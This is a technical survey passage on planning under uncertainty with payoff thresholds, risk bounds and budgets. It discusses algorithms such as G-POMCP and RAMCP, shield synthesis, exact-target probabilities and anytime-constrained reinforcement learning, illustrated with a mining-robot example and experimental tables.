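Subtracting a fixed penalty K from the payoff of any run that earns less than 5 can replace the guarantee, but for the mining robot K must be larger than 87.5. With a smaller penalty, the robot does better on average by taking a risk. If K is 85, the best policy tries the safe mode three times, then risks using mode 1, and fails in 0.64% of runs. The penalty needed depends on the probabilities in the model, whereas the actions allowed under the guarantee don't.

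### The exact best average

The method finds a policy whose average is close to the best. In 2017, Chatterjee and colleagues described finding the exact optimum as an open problem, even when the planner can see the state. The problem is hard because early choices affect which later ones are allowed. For example, the mining robot with a threshold of 12 can make one attempt in the safe mode only because it will sense the type if the attempt fails.

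When the threshold equals the guaranteed value at the start, keeping only the actions that give the maximum in the equation for F can exclude good policies, although this has been suggested as a way to make the problem easier. Suppose the first action leads by chance to one of two states, with guaranteed values of 10 and 20, and the remaining requirement is 10 in both. In the second state, the planner can safely choose an action that guarantees only 10 if its average is higher.

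When 1/γ is an integer, the rewards are whole numbers, the threshold is rational and the planner can see the state, only finitely many augmented states matter, so a designer can delete the unsafe actions and solve the remaining MDP exactly. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) uses the same finiteness to track several thresholds at once. Its automaton reads a run's rewards and identifies which of n intervals contains their discounted sum. Building a separate automaton for each threshold and combining them would take a number of memory states exponential in n.

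Their construction needs a number only proportional to n, because the remaining requirements for different thresholds move apart quickly. If two thresholds differ by 1 and γ = 1/2, their remaining requirements differ by 1,024 after ten steps. Soon at most one threshold is still undecided, and the automaton only has to store that threshold and its remaining requirement. Bertrand and colleagues use this to maximise the average of a utility that can jump at each threshold. A jump works like the penalty K, so it discourages low payoffs without ruling them out.

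### Searching among the allowed actions

With hidden states and a large model, the planner cannot work out the best policy in advance. Chatterjee and colleagues adapted POMCP, a search algorithm that David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. Before each decision, POMCP simulates many possible futures and builds a tree of the histories they produce. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, describe the process, which for each simulation amounts to the following:

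1. Draw a possible current state from a stored sample of states that represents the belief.
2. Simulate actions from there. At a history h already in the tree, choose the action a with the highest V(ha) + c√(log N(h)/N(ha)), where V is the average payoff so far, N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a history not yet in the tree, add it and continue with a simple rule, such as choosing actions at random, up to a fixed number of steps.
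4. Use the resulting payoff to update the averages and counts along the path.

When the time for the decision runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest average, receives an observation and starts again from the new history.

The adapted version, G-POMCP, stores the belief support and the remaining requirement with each history in the tree. It chooses only allowed actions, both when it acts and when it simulates. It restricts the simulations so that they reflect what the planner will be able to do. With a threshold of 12, a simulation that let the mining robot gamble on mode 1 after a failed attempt would give the safe mode a value of 39 instead of its true value of 35.

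Sheng and colleagues tested the same choice in POMCP with some states forbidden. Checking every simulated action generally gave higher average payoffs than checking only the next real action.

G-POMCP's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the search works. The simulations stop after a finite number of steps, but the guaranteed values cover the entire infinite run, so every run still meets the threshold even if a short search lowers the average. If the beliefs are exact, the estimated average converges to the best one as the number and depth of simulations grow.

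G-POMCP's guarantee also holds when the sample that represents the belief misses unlikely states, because the method updates the exact belief support separately, using only the list of possible transitions and observations. If the mining robot represented its initial belief by ten states drawn at random, there would be a 35% chance that none of them was type 2. A planner that treated the sampled states as the whole belief support would then consider mode 1 safe. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the version of their method that checks only the next real action, and recommend a large sample.

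### Experiments

Chatterjee and colleagues tested G-POMCP on the mining robot and two standard families of problems. In Hallway, a robot moves through a grid with walls and traps. Depending on the version, a trap either damages the robot permanently or spins it round, making its location less certain. In RockSample, a rover uses an imprecise sensor to look for valuable rocks. The search looked up to 1,000 steps ahead.

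| Problem | States | Actions | Observations | Preparation time | Average delay per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining robot | 7 | 4 | 6 | Under 0.001 s | Under 0.009 s |
| Hallway | 2,039 | 3 | 18 | 2.02 s | 1.308 s |
| RockSample | 10,207 | 7 | 168 | 184 s | 0.816 s |

The paper labels the smallest problem "tiger", but its size matches that of the mining robot problem. Preparation took about 90 times longer for RockSample than for Hallway, although RockSample has only five times as many states. The planner does this preparation only once for each model, because the guaranteed values don't depend on the threshold.

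The delay recurs at every decision, and a second or so could be too long for a fast-moving robot. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this delay by computing a finite controller in advance.

Raising the threshold lowered the average payoff in all three problems, but by very different amounts. In RockSample, the average stayed around 15.7 for thresholds up to 6 and dropped to 11.3 above 6.5. In the Hallway version with spinning traps, it fell steadily from about 7,137 at a threshold of 0 to about 6,161 at 5,150. Guaranteeing a payoff of 5,150 therefore reduced the robot's average by about 14%.

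The best possible average is known only for the mining robot problem. There, the search averaged about 44.7 at a threshold of 0, where the optimum is 45. It averaged about 36 for thresholds from 1 to 12, where the optimum falls from just under 37.5 to 35, and 25 for thresholds above 12.5, which is optimal. The results for the other two problems don't show how much more a better search could have earned. The Hallway averages may also be imprecise, because they come from as few as 20 runs per threshold, compared with 1,000 for the mining robot.

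A designer can use such results to choose a threshold. In RockSample, guaranteeing a payoff of 6 barely reduced the average, so there would be little reason to guarantee less. Guaranteeing slightly more than 6.5 reduced the average by more than a quarter.

### When the planner cannot see its rewards

The exact method needs observable rewards, meaning the planner can work out each reward from its action and observation. In a 2018 follow-up, Chatterjee and colleagues add that each action must earn the same reward in every possible starting state, since the planner has not yet received an observation. The mining robot meets both conditions because its only reward comes when it leaves the "mined" state, which it can recognise.

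Without observable rewards, the planner can't calculate exactly how much reward it still needs, and its uncertainty about past rewards can be linked to its uncertainty about future ones. Suppose the planner is in one of two situations, A or B, and never observes which. Its first action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and its second gives 0 in A and 2 in B. With γ = 1/2, the discounted total is 1 in both. But a calculation that takes the worst case at each step finds a guaranteed value of 0, because it combines the 0 from B's first step with the 0 from A's second, though no run contains both.

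An exact method would have to track such links, which is at least as hard as solving the target discounted-sum problem. The step-by-step calculation is still safe because the real reward is never below the minimum it uses. In the example, however, it would reject a threshold of 1 even though every run meets it.

A designer can often avoid the problem by adding a sensor that reports the reward, even if the sensor is imperfect. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) suggests that if a robot's battery reading may be wrong by up to ε, the robot should assume it has ε less charge than the sensor indicates. The same conservative correction would work for a measured reward.

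### Later work

Ajdarów and colleagues use the same two stages as G-POMCP, but replace the payoff threshold with a battery that must never run out. For each support and action, their planner stores the lowest battery charge at which the action is allowed, then runs POMCP on the allowed actions. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for two-player games in which a player's energy must never fall below zero. It stores a minimum energy for each move instead of a single best move. If a robot finds a doorway blocked, it can take any other route for which it has enough energy, without recalculating its plan. Like the allowed actions for payoff thresholds, these minimums permit every strategy that works.

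Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, combine a guarantee with the best average for a different kind of payoff, based on averages over short stretches of an infinite run. For example, a power plant may have to average 10 MW in every hour, not just over a day. When the maximum length of the stretches is fixed and the states are visible, they solve the combined problem in polynomial time.

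Their policies need to switch only once, from maximising the average to securing the guarantee. This works because their payoff doesn't depend on any finite initial part of the run, so the planner loses nothing by pursuing the average first. With discounting, early rewards count most, and a planner that ignored the threshold at first might never be able to meet it.

Some recent methods still track the remaining requirement but relax the guarantee. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) adds this requirement to the state so that a learning system can maximise the probability of reaching a threshold. This objective ignores how much a run earns beyond the threshold. For the mining robot with a threshold of 5, sensing at once and trying the safe mode twice before sensing would score equally well because both always reach 5, although they average 25 and 37 respectively.

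Relaxing the guarantee also makes it harder to say which actions are allowed. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that, when safety means avoiding forbidden states, a shield cannot fully guarantee a risk bound and also permit everything a safe policy might do. Its two proposed shields each give up part of one of these aims. One assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise, and the other assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible. A guarantee on every run needs no such assumption, because each run must meet the threshold by itself.

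No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend G-POMCP directly to larger models, but research on forbidden states has addressed G-POMCP's main bottleneck, the number of belief supports. In one comparison, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) could not compute a support-based shield for a refuelling problem because there were too many supports to explore. On TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing problem, no support was safe. A payoff guarantee would face the same two difficulties, since it also has to cover every state consistent with the planner's observations.

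In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the number of supports by dividing a model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. They compute a shield for each part and check that the robot can pass safely from one to the next. This let them handle environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could. Their shields cover forbidden states and goals but ignore rewards. To apply this approach to a payoff threshold, a designer would also have to pass guaranteed values between the parts, because how much the robot must earn in one part depends on what it can still earn in the others.

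## Allowing a small probability of missing the payoff threshold

Requiring every run to meet the payoff threshold can greatly lower the average payoff. For the mining robot, using mode 1 immediately yields 45 on average but fails in 10% of runs, so any guaranteed threshold above zero rules it out. A designer who can accept a 10% chance of failure could still use it.

In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues studied this trade-off. Given a payoff threshold t and a risk bound α, the task is to find the policy with the highest average payoff among those that satisfy

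Pr(Disc(ρ) < t) ≤ α

With α = 0 this is guaranteed payoff optimisation, and with α = 1 it is ordinary planning for the best average.

Combining the two aims avoids a weakness of each. Suppose one policy pays 10,000 with probability 1%, another pays 100 with probability 99%, and both otherwise pay nothing. A planner that only maximises the average payoff would choose the first, which averages 100 against 99, even though it pays nothing 99% of the time. A planner that only maximises the probability of reaching 100 would choose the second, but it would be indifferent between a policy that always pays 100 and one that always pays 200.

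Earlier work mostly maximised the probability alone. White (1993), in *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes*, derived an equation for the best achievable probability when the planner can see the state. Let F(s, x) be the lowest possible probability of missing the remaining requirement x from state s. Then

F(s, x) = min over a of Σ δ(s′ | s, a) F(s′, (x − r(s, a))/γ)

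*Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* (Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, 2016) covers problems with hidden states and an undiscounted cost budget. For example, the driver of an electric car wants to arrive before the battery runs out. The planner keeps a belief over pairs of a state and a remaining budget. If it observes its costs, every pair in the belief has the same remaining budget.

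A chance constraint ignores the size of a shortfall. With a threshold of 5, a mining robot that has failed four times in the safe mode can no longer reach 5, so the constraint places no further limit on what it does. It can then gamble on mode 1, even if that means earning nothing instead of 3.125.

### Cutting the run short

Discounting lets the planner replace the infinite horizon with a finite one. Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, counting 0 as a possible reward. The rewards after the first N steps can then change the payoff by at most γᴺD/(1 − γ). Chatterjee and colleagues choose N so that this is at most half of a permitted error ε:

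γᴺ · D ≤ (1 − γ) · ε/2

With γ = 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the condition is 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so 117 steps are enough. Halving ε adds only 14 steps.

The planner must also lower the threshold by ε/2, because a run that only just reaches t may accumulate some of its payoff after step N. Solving the shortened problem gives a policy whose payoff falls below t − ε with probability at most α, and whose average payoff is within ε of the best for the original problem. A designer who can't accept a threshold below t can plan for t + ε instead, but this may exclude policies that only just meet t.

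When a small probability of failure is allowed, a payoff threshold is easier to handle than a ban on forbidden states. If states are hidden and the horizon is infinite, no algorithm can solve every planning problem with such a ban, because a violation at step 10,000 counts as much as one at step 1. Discounting makes later payoffs count less, so a planner that accepts a small error can ignore everything after a certain step.

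### Storing the payoff in the state

With a finite horizon N, the designer can express the payoff threshold t as a set of forbidden states. Each state of the new model is a triple (s, i, x), where s is the original state, i is the number of steps taken and x is the discounted payoff so far. The forbidden states are the triples (s, N, x) with x < t. The probability of entering one of them is the probability of missing the threshold, so RAO* could in principle find a policy. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this reduction and explain why they did not rely on it.

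One drawback is that the new model can be very large. With two possible rewards per step and γ = 0.95, no two reward sequences have the same total, so 117 steps can produce 2¹¹⁷ totals, more than 10³⁵.

RAO* also returns only deterministic policies. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues themselves noted that random ones can do better.

Stopping RAO* early causes another problem. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the start state leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first, action a gives a reward of 10, while action b is equally likely to give a reward of 10,000 or a loss. In the second, a loss is certain. Any loss falls below the payoff threshold of 1, and the risk limit is 2/3.

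Suppose RAO* stops before exploring the second state, when its risk estimate for that state may still be zero. Choosing b then appears to carry a risk of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, well within the limit, but the true risk is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, which exceeds it.

### RAMCP

Chatterjee and colleagues' own algorithm, RAMCP (risk-aware POMCP), makes the opposite assumption about what it has not explored. It counts every possible future as a failure until a simulation has reached the threshold there. Each decision works as follows:

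1. Simulate many futures up to the horizon, as POMCP does, and record the average payoffs in a search tree.
2. Whenever a simulated run reaches the threshold, copy its history into a second tree, which contains only successful histories and their beginnings. Calculate the exact beliefs and observation probabilities along it.
3. Use the second tree to update an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk.
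4. When time runs out, solve a linear program over the second tree to get a probability for each possible next action.
5. Draw an action from these probabilities, carry it out, and update the threshold and the permitted risk. Keep the parts of both trees that continue from the new history.

The upper bound U is 0 for a complete successful history and 1 for any history outside the second tree. For the others, RAMCP calculates it backwards from the end:

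U(h, a) = 1 − Σₒ Pr(o | h, a) · (1 − U(hao))

U(h) = min over a of U(h, a)

Here hao is the history h followed by action a and observation o.

For the mining robot with a threshold of 5, U starts at 1. If the robot uses mode 1 immediately in the first successful simulation, U falls to 0.1, because that mode mines the ore with probability 0.9. If the robot senses type 1 ore and then mines it in another simulation, the bound for sensing is also 0.1, because type 2 still counts as a failure. Once a simulation has succeeded with type 2 as well, the bound for sensing falls to 0, which shows that the robot can avoid all risk of missing the threshold.

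U can't be too low, because there is always a policy whose risk is at most U. That policy takes the action that gives the minimum at each point in the second tree and any action outside it.

For the linear program, RAMCP extends the second tree with the observations that have not yet led to a success. These branches still count as failures, but the program uses the simulations to estimate their payoffs. It maximises the estimated average subject to

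Σ x(h) ≥ 1 − α

where the sum runs over the complete successful histories and x(h) is the probability that the policy produces h. RAlph's linear program has a similar form but relies on learned estimates of risk, whereas RAMCP counts only the successes it has found.

After a reward r, the new threshold is (t − r)/γ, the remaining requirement. The new risk allowance is the risk that the linear program's plan assigned to the action and observation that occurred. Suppose the mining robot has a risk bound of 5% and plans to toss a coin, using mode 1 on heads and the safest policy on tails. If the coin shows tails, its allowance is 0 from then on. If it shows heads and the ore turns out to be of type 2, the robot has already failed, so the allowance is 1. Weighted by their probabilities, the allowances of all the branches add up to the original 5%. (The paper's formula for the new allowance gives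 the probability of success, evidently by mistake, since the next step uses it as a limit on failure.)

Let u be the value of U after the first search. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the probability of missing the threshold is at most the larger of u and α. If u is at most α, the policy meets the risk bound, however short the search was. If u is above α, RAMCP chooses the action with the lowest U and continues to minimise risk afterwards. RAMCP gives no warning when this happens, but a designer can detect it before the first action by comparing u with α.

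A value of u above α doesn't prove that the risk bound is impossible to meet, because the search may not have found enough successful runs. As the search time grows, u approaches the lowest achievable risk and, if some policy meets the bound, the average approaches the best possible.

Like G-POMCP, RAMCP requires visible rewards, so that all runs with the same history have the same payoff. Chatterjee and colleagues say they could extend RAMCP to hidden rewards by tracking a probability distribution over the payoff so far, much as Hou and colleagues do with the remaining budget. With a finite horizon, the extension takes more computation but doesn't require solving the target discounted-sum problem.

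### Experiments

Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on versions of the Hallway problem in which some squares contain tasks. A robot that enters one attempts the task and receives either a reward or a penalty. The tasks differ in their expected rewards and risks, and each disappears after one attempt. The payoff threshold was 10 in all three problems they reported.

| Problem | States | γ | Steps |
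|---|---|---|---|
| Large, hidden states | 67,584 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Visible states | 4,512 | 0.98 | 120 |
| Small, hidden states | 7,680 | 0.8 | 35 |

They started from the risk that ordinary POMCP took and lowered the bound until RAMCP no longer found a policy that met it. For each bound they averaged 1,000 runs, with five seconds of search before the first action and a tenth of a second before each later one. Tighter bounds generally lowered the average payoff, with some exceptions that they attribute to searches too short to come close to the best policy. The main bottleneck was calculating exact beliefs for the second tree. Approximate beliefs would be faster but would weaken the guarantee.

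Chatterjee and colleagues write that the stated risk, the larger of u and α, is roughly a lower bound on the observed failure rate. Their theorem makes the stated risk an upper bound, so this is presumably a slip. The theorem also covers only the payoff within the horizon. In the large problem, a reward at step 30 still counts for about 21% of its full value, so a 30-step guarantee provides little assurance about an infinite run.

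The largest differences appeared when they restricted RAMCP to deterministic policies:

| Problem | Risk bound | Average, deterministic | Average, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, hidden states | 41% | 645.0 | 1,166.8 |
| Small, hidden states | 30% | 107.5 | 695.8 |

### Why randomising helps

The mining robot shows where such differences come from. With a threshold of 5 and a risk bound of 5%, these are some of its options:

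| Policy | Risk | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Try the safe mode up to twice, then sense | 0 | 37 |
| Try the safe mode once, then use mode 1 | 4% | 39 |
| Use mode 1 at once | 10% | 45 |
| Toss a coin between the first and third policies | 5% | 41 |

The best deterministic policy within the bound averages 39. Using mode 1 at once adds 0.8 to the average for each percentage point of risk, while trying the safe mode first adds only 0.5. A deterministic robot has to take all of the risk of using mode 1 at once or none of it, but a robot can take half of that risk by flipping a coin to choose whether to use it at once.

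In the example where RAO* stopped early, the second state makes a loss certain in half of all runs. A deterministic planner must choose a in the first state, because b would raise the risk to 3/4, above the limit of 2/3. A randomised planner can choose b with probability 2/3, which brings the risk to 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 2/3. This raises the average by more than 400, because b offers an even chance of the reward of 10,000.

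With a single risk bound and a finite horizon, the planner needs to mix at most two deterministic policies. RAMCP finds the mixture with a linear program, whereas the deterministic version needs a mixed-integer program, which requires some variables to be whole numbers and can take far longer to solve.

The 5% limit then applies to the risk averaged over the coin toss. Once the coin has selected mode 1, the robot faces a risk of 10%, twice the stated limit. If it planned again with the original 5% limit, it would abandon the gamble, and the average of 41 would no longer hold. RAMCP avoids this inconsistency by carrying forward the risk allowance the plan assigned. A limit that holds before the toss may be just what the designer of a fleet of robots needs, but it is harder to defend to a person whose safety depends on one run after the toss.

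### Measuring the risk of a given policy

RAMCP's error ε applies to the threshold, so its guarantee concerns payoffs below t − ε. A designer may also want to know how likely a particular policy is to miss t itself. Fixing a policy with finite memory turns the model into a finite Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with no choices.

The obvious way to bound the probability that the payoff ends above t is to follow all possible runs for n steps. If no reward exceeds μ in absolute value, later rewards can change the payoff by at most μγⁿ/(1 − γ). Let Aₙ be the total probability of the runs that are certain by step n to end above t, and Bₙ the total probability of those certain to end below it. The probability of ending above t then lies between Aₙ and 1 − Bₙ.

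This interval may never become narrow. Suppose the mining robot tries the safe mode up to twice and then senses the type, and the threshold is 6.25. Its payoff is 50 with probability 0.6, 25 with probability 0.24 and exactly 6.25 with probability 0.16. However many steps the calculation covers, it includes a margin for later rewards, so we cannot determine from it whether a payoff of exactly 6.25 meets the threshold, and thus whether the risk of missing the threshold is 0 or 16%.

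Toyonaga and Nakao (2000), in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, ran into a version of this problem when they computed the probability in White's equation. They bounded it between two estimates, one assuming that a run earns nothing after n steps and the other that it earns the maximum at every later step. As n grows, the estimates converge to the same limit except at thresholds where the probability jumps. The calculations were also laborious. In a model with three states, three actions and γ = 0.05, eight rounds produced a function with 10,857 jumps.

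Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, show that for a Markov chain the gap 1 − Aₙ − Bₙ shrinks to the probability e that the payoff is exactly t. They also show how to compute e exactly. The calculation can then stop when

1 − e − Aₙ − Bₙ ≤ ε

Aₙ is then within ε of the probability of a payoff above t, and Aₙ + e is within ε of the probability of a payoff of at least t. The left side shrinks to zero, so the calculation always stops. In the example, e is 0.16 and Aₙ reaches 0.84, so the probability of earning at least 6.25 is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.

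The error ε now applies to the probability, while the threshold stays exactly t. Approximating the probability this way settles whether the risk is within α, unless the risk equals α, in which case no approximation can settle it. Bertrand and colleagues leave open how long the calculation may take and whether the probability of exceeding a threshold is always a rational number that a computer can find exactly.

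### Runs that pay exactly the threshold

A run has a payoff of exactly t if its remaining requirement always equals the payoff of the rest of the run. Bertrand and colleagues divide such runs into those whose remaining requirement takes finitely many values and those whose remaining requirement takes infinitely many. They prove that the second group has probability zero in every finite Markov chain.

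Their proof uses the fact that a run of a finite chain, with probability one, eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and in which every state can be reached from every other. Within such a group, either the probability of paying exactly a given value v is zero, or every run pays v. The argument has three steps:

1. Let p be the highest probability with which any state in the group produces any single payoff, and suppose that p is positive and that state s produces v with probability p. This probability is an average, over the possible next states, of the probability of meeting the new requirement exactly. None of those probabilities can exceed p, so all of them must equal p. The same is true after any number of steps.
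2. Suppose that some run from s pays a different amount v′. After n steps of this run, the payoff of the rest of it differs from the remaining requirement for v by |v − v′|/γⁿ. Both are payoffs that some run from the current state can have.
3. That difference grows without limit, but all possible payoffs lie between fixed bounds. No such run can exist, so every run from s pays v.

Every state in the group can produce some payoff with probability p, so by the same reasoning, each state has only one possible payoff. A run with payoff exactly t can therefore have only finitely many remaining requirements once it is in the group, except for a set of runs with total probability zero.

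A finite automaton can track the runs with finitely many values. Bertrand and colleagues show that if the rewards are whole numbers, and γ = c/d and t = a/b in lowest terms, then every remaining requirement of such a run is a multiple of 1/(bc). Only finitely many of these multiples lie between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, so the automaton can store the current requirement and reject the run as soon as the requirement leaves this finite set. The probability that the chain never triggers a rejection is e.

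For the mining robot with t = 6.25, a run that reaches the "mined" state after four steps has remaining requirements of 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. It then earns 100, so the requirement drops to 0 and stays there. A run that reaches the "mined" state after two steps earns 100 when its remaining requirement is only 25. The requirement becomes −150 and leaves the list because the run's payoff exceeds t.

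The method works for the discount factors that planners use in practice. With γ = 0.95 = 19/20, rewards of 0 or 1 and a whole-number threshold, the list contains the 381 multiples of 1/19 from 0 to 20. A comparator automaton for "at least t" works for every threshold only if 1/γ is an integer. Bertrand and colleagues don't need this condition because they can ignore any set of runs with probability zero. The method's running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and in the values of b, d and μ, so it can be long if these values are large.

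They also give a faster test of whether any single payoff has positive probability. One can only if the chain can reach a group of states that it never leaves and that contains a state whose lowest and highest possible future payoffs are equal. The mining robot's final state is an example, since both are 0. If chance keeps affecting the rewards forever in every group that the chain never leaves, e is zero for every threshold and the simple calculation is enough.

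The same result suggests a simpler remedy in the other cases, which is to replace the calculation's general margin for later rewards with the lowest and highest future payoffs from each state. Runs with a payoff of exactly t then become decided when they reach a state where these two values are equal, apart from exceptions with probability zero. In the mining robot example, this happens as soon as the second attempt in the safe mode fails, because the future payoff, counted from that step, is then certain to be 25.

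### Exact targets when the planner can choose

Exact targets are harder to handle in MDPs than in Markov chains, because a planner can deliberately follow a sequence that would have probability zero in a Markov chain. For MDPs, Bertrand and colleagues can compute the lowest probability of a payoff of exactly t over all policies, and the highest over policies with finite memory. In both cases, some deterministic policy with a known memory bound achieves that probability. They extend the second result to games in which the planner has finite memory and its opponent may use any strategy.

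Computing the highest probability of success over all policies remains an open problem. It includes the question of whether some infinite sequence of rewards has a discounted sum of exactly t, which Boker, Henzinger and Otop studied. A planner that chooses freely between two rewards at each step can succeed with probability one if and only if such a sequence exists.

Finite memory can make all the difference. In an example by Bertrand and colleagues, the model has one state, the planner chooses a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, γ is 2/3 and the target is 3/2. One way to succeed is to earn 1 whenever the remaining requirement is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The requirement then always stays between 0 and 3/2, so the payoff is exactly 3/2. The successive requirements are

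3/2, 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32, 27/64, …

The denominators keep growing whichever rewards the planner chooses, so no value recurs. A planner that can store these increasingly long fractions succeeds with probability one.

Only a policy with unlimited memory can succeed with positive probability. Any policy with finite memory, even a randomized one, turns the model into a finite Markov chain. Runs with infinitely many remaining requirements have probability zero in such a chain, and they are the only runs here that reach the target.

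The example depends on requiring a payoff of exactly 3/2. To earn at least 3/2, the planner needs no memory, since it can choose 1 every time. Bertrand and colleagues are working to extend their threshold results from Markov chains to systems with choices. For now, a designer can use another method to find a finite-memory policy and then measure its risk with their stopping rule.

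## Budgets without discounting and long-run averages

Many budgets should not be discounted. A litre of fuel burned at the end of a journey empties the tank as much as one burned at the start. If a task ends after a known number of steps, the designer can limit the undiscounted sum of its costs. If it never ends, a limit on the average cost per step may be more suitable. A running total is easier to track without a discount factor, but a long-run average does not depend on any finite part of the run.

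### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning with a budget that no run may exceed at any step. With budget d, horizon H and cost cᵢ at step i, every run must satisfy

c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ d for every k < H

Among the policies that meet this anytime constraint, the planner looks for the one with the highest average reward.

Suppose a planner has a budget of 5 and three steps. At each step it can take an option or skip it at no cost. The options are worth 6, 5 and 4, and cost 3, 3 and 2. These are the totals it can reach without breaking the budget:

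| Point in the run | Reachable totals | Most it can still earn |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first option | 0 | 10 |
| Before the second option | 0 or 3 | 9 from a total of 0, 4 from a total of 3 |
| Before the third option | 0 or 3 | 4 from either total |
| End | 0, 2, 3 or 5 | 0 |

A total of 6 never appears, because a planner that has already spent 3 can't take the second option. The best plan takes the first and third options, which are worth 10 and use the whole budget.

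Nothing is random here, so the planner can fix its choices in advance. Suppose instead that the first option costs 3 or 0, with equal probability. A planner that tracks this cost can take all three options if the first cost 0 and skip the second if it cost 3. It earns 15 or 10, for an average of 12.5. A planner that chooses based only on the current step must allow for a cost of 3, so it can never take both the first and second options, and it earns at most 10.

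McMahan and Zhu prove that a planner can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward by forgetting how much of its budget it has used. In their example, the first step uses either the whole budget d or none of it, with equal probability, and the second offers a large reward that also costs d. A planner that remembers the first cost collects the reward in half of all runs, but one that forgets it can never take the reward without risking going over budget. Limiting the expected cost to d doesn't solve the problem, because a planner could then toss a coin to decide whether to take the reward and would spend 2d in a quarter of runs.

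McMahan and Zhu show that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the step, the state and the total cost so far, so the planner doesn't need to store the individual costs.

### Building the augmented states forwards

Each augmented state is a pair (s, C), where C is the cost so far. McMahan and Zhu build the list of pairs from the start of the run:

1. Begin with the initial state and a total of 0.
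2. For each pair (s, C) at the current step, find the actions that cannot take the total above d, whatever they turn out to cost.
3. Add every pair (s′, C + c) that could follow one of these actions.
4. Repeat until the last step.

The planner then works backwards through the list. If costs are fixed, the most it can still earn on average from step i is

V(i, s, C) = max over a with C + c(s, a) ≤ d of [ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s′ | s, a) V(i + 1, s′, C + c(s, a)) ]

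Building the list forwards leaves out totals that no run within the budget could produce, but it can still include dead ends. If the budget in the example were 4 and the third option were compulsory, a total of 3 after two steps would be within the budget, but the next step would raise it to 5. The backward calculation gives such pairs a value of minus infinity, so the planner avoids them. There are no dead ends if every state has an action that adds nothing to the total.

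The number of different totals largely determines how long the calculation takes. If costs are non-negative whole numbers, there are at most d + 1 totals within a budget of d. Over 20 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 each, there are 21 possible totals, compared with about a million discounted totals for γ = 2/3. Without discounting, the order of the costs doesn't matter, so many runs share the same total. But if the possible costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has a different total, and the number of totals can double at each step.

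### How hard the problem is

The three-step example is a knapsack problem in which each step offers one item. McMahan and Zhu use this correspondence to prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions, and fixed whole-number costs and rewards. The difficulty comes from large or very precise costs. If the number of digits in each cost grows only logarithmically with the size of the model, the exact method runs in polynomial time.

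Random choices don't help a planner get a higher average reward under a budget, although they can greatly increase it under a risk bound. The planner can replace any randomised policy that keeps to the budget with one that chooses the best of the actions the original might have taken. This creates no new runs, so the budget still holds, and the average reward is at least as high.

With a single budget, a planner can easily find a policy that satisfies the constraint by working backwards to minimise the highest total. With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. Suppose a planner must assign each job to one of two machines, and each machine has exactly half the capacity needed for all the jobs. Jobs of size 5, 3 and 2 fit if the first goes on one machine and the others go on the second, but jobs of size 3, 3 and 2 don't fit because no selection of them adds up to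 4. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding even a poor policy within both budgets whenever one exists.

### Exceeding the budget slightly

McMahan and Zhu allow the cost to exceed the budget by a small amount ε. Their method rounds each cost down to a multiple of a unit ℓ, which leaves far fewer possible totals. Rounding lowers each cost by less than ℓ, so over H steps the true total exceeds the budget by at most Hℓ. Choosing ℓ = ε/H keeps the excess within ε. Any policy that stays within the budget under the true costs also does so under the rounded costs, so the policy the method finds earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget.

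In the three-step example, rounding to multiples of 2 gives each option a cost of 2. Two options then appear to fit within the budget, so the planner takes the first two, which earn 11 but have a true total cost of 6. A more realistic unit is much smaller, such as 0.01 for 100 steps, a budget of 50 and a permitted excess of 1. At most 5,001 rounded totals then fit within the budget. For a fixed number of budgets, the method runs in polynomial time if no single cost is too large compared with the budget or the size of the model.

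A designer who can't accept any excess can plan with a budget of d − ε. The true cost then stays within d, but the average reward may drop sharply. In the example, the best plan within a budget of 5 earns 10, while the best within 4.9 earns 6, because no two options fit within the smaller budget.

McMahan and Zhu tested the methods on knapsack-like problems with random costs and rewards between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximate method handled 100 steps in about two seconds when it could exceed the budget by 10%. For up to 50 steps, the version that had to stay within budget earned nearly as much as the version that could overspend. The optimal reward lies between the two, so both were close to it. Results may be worse on problems where one or two large costs decide what fits.

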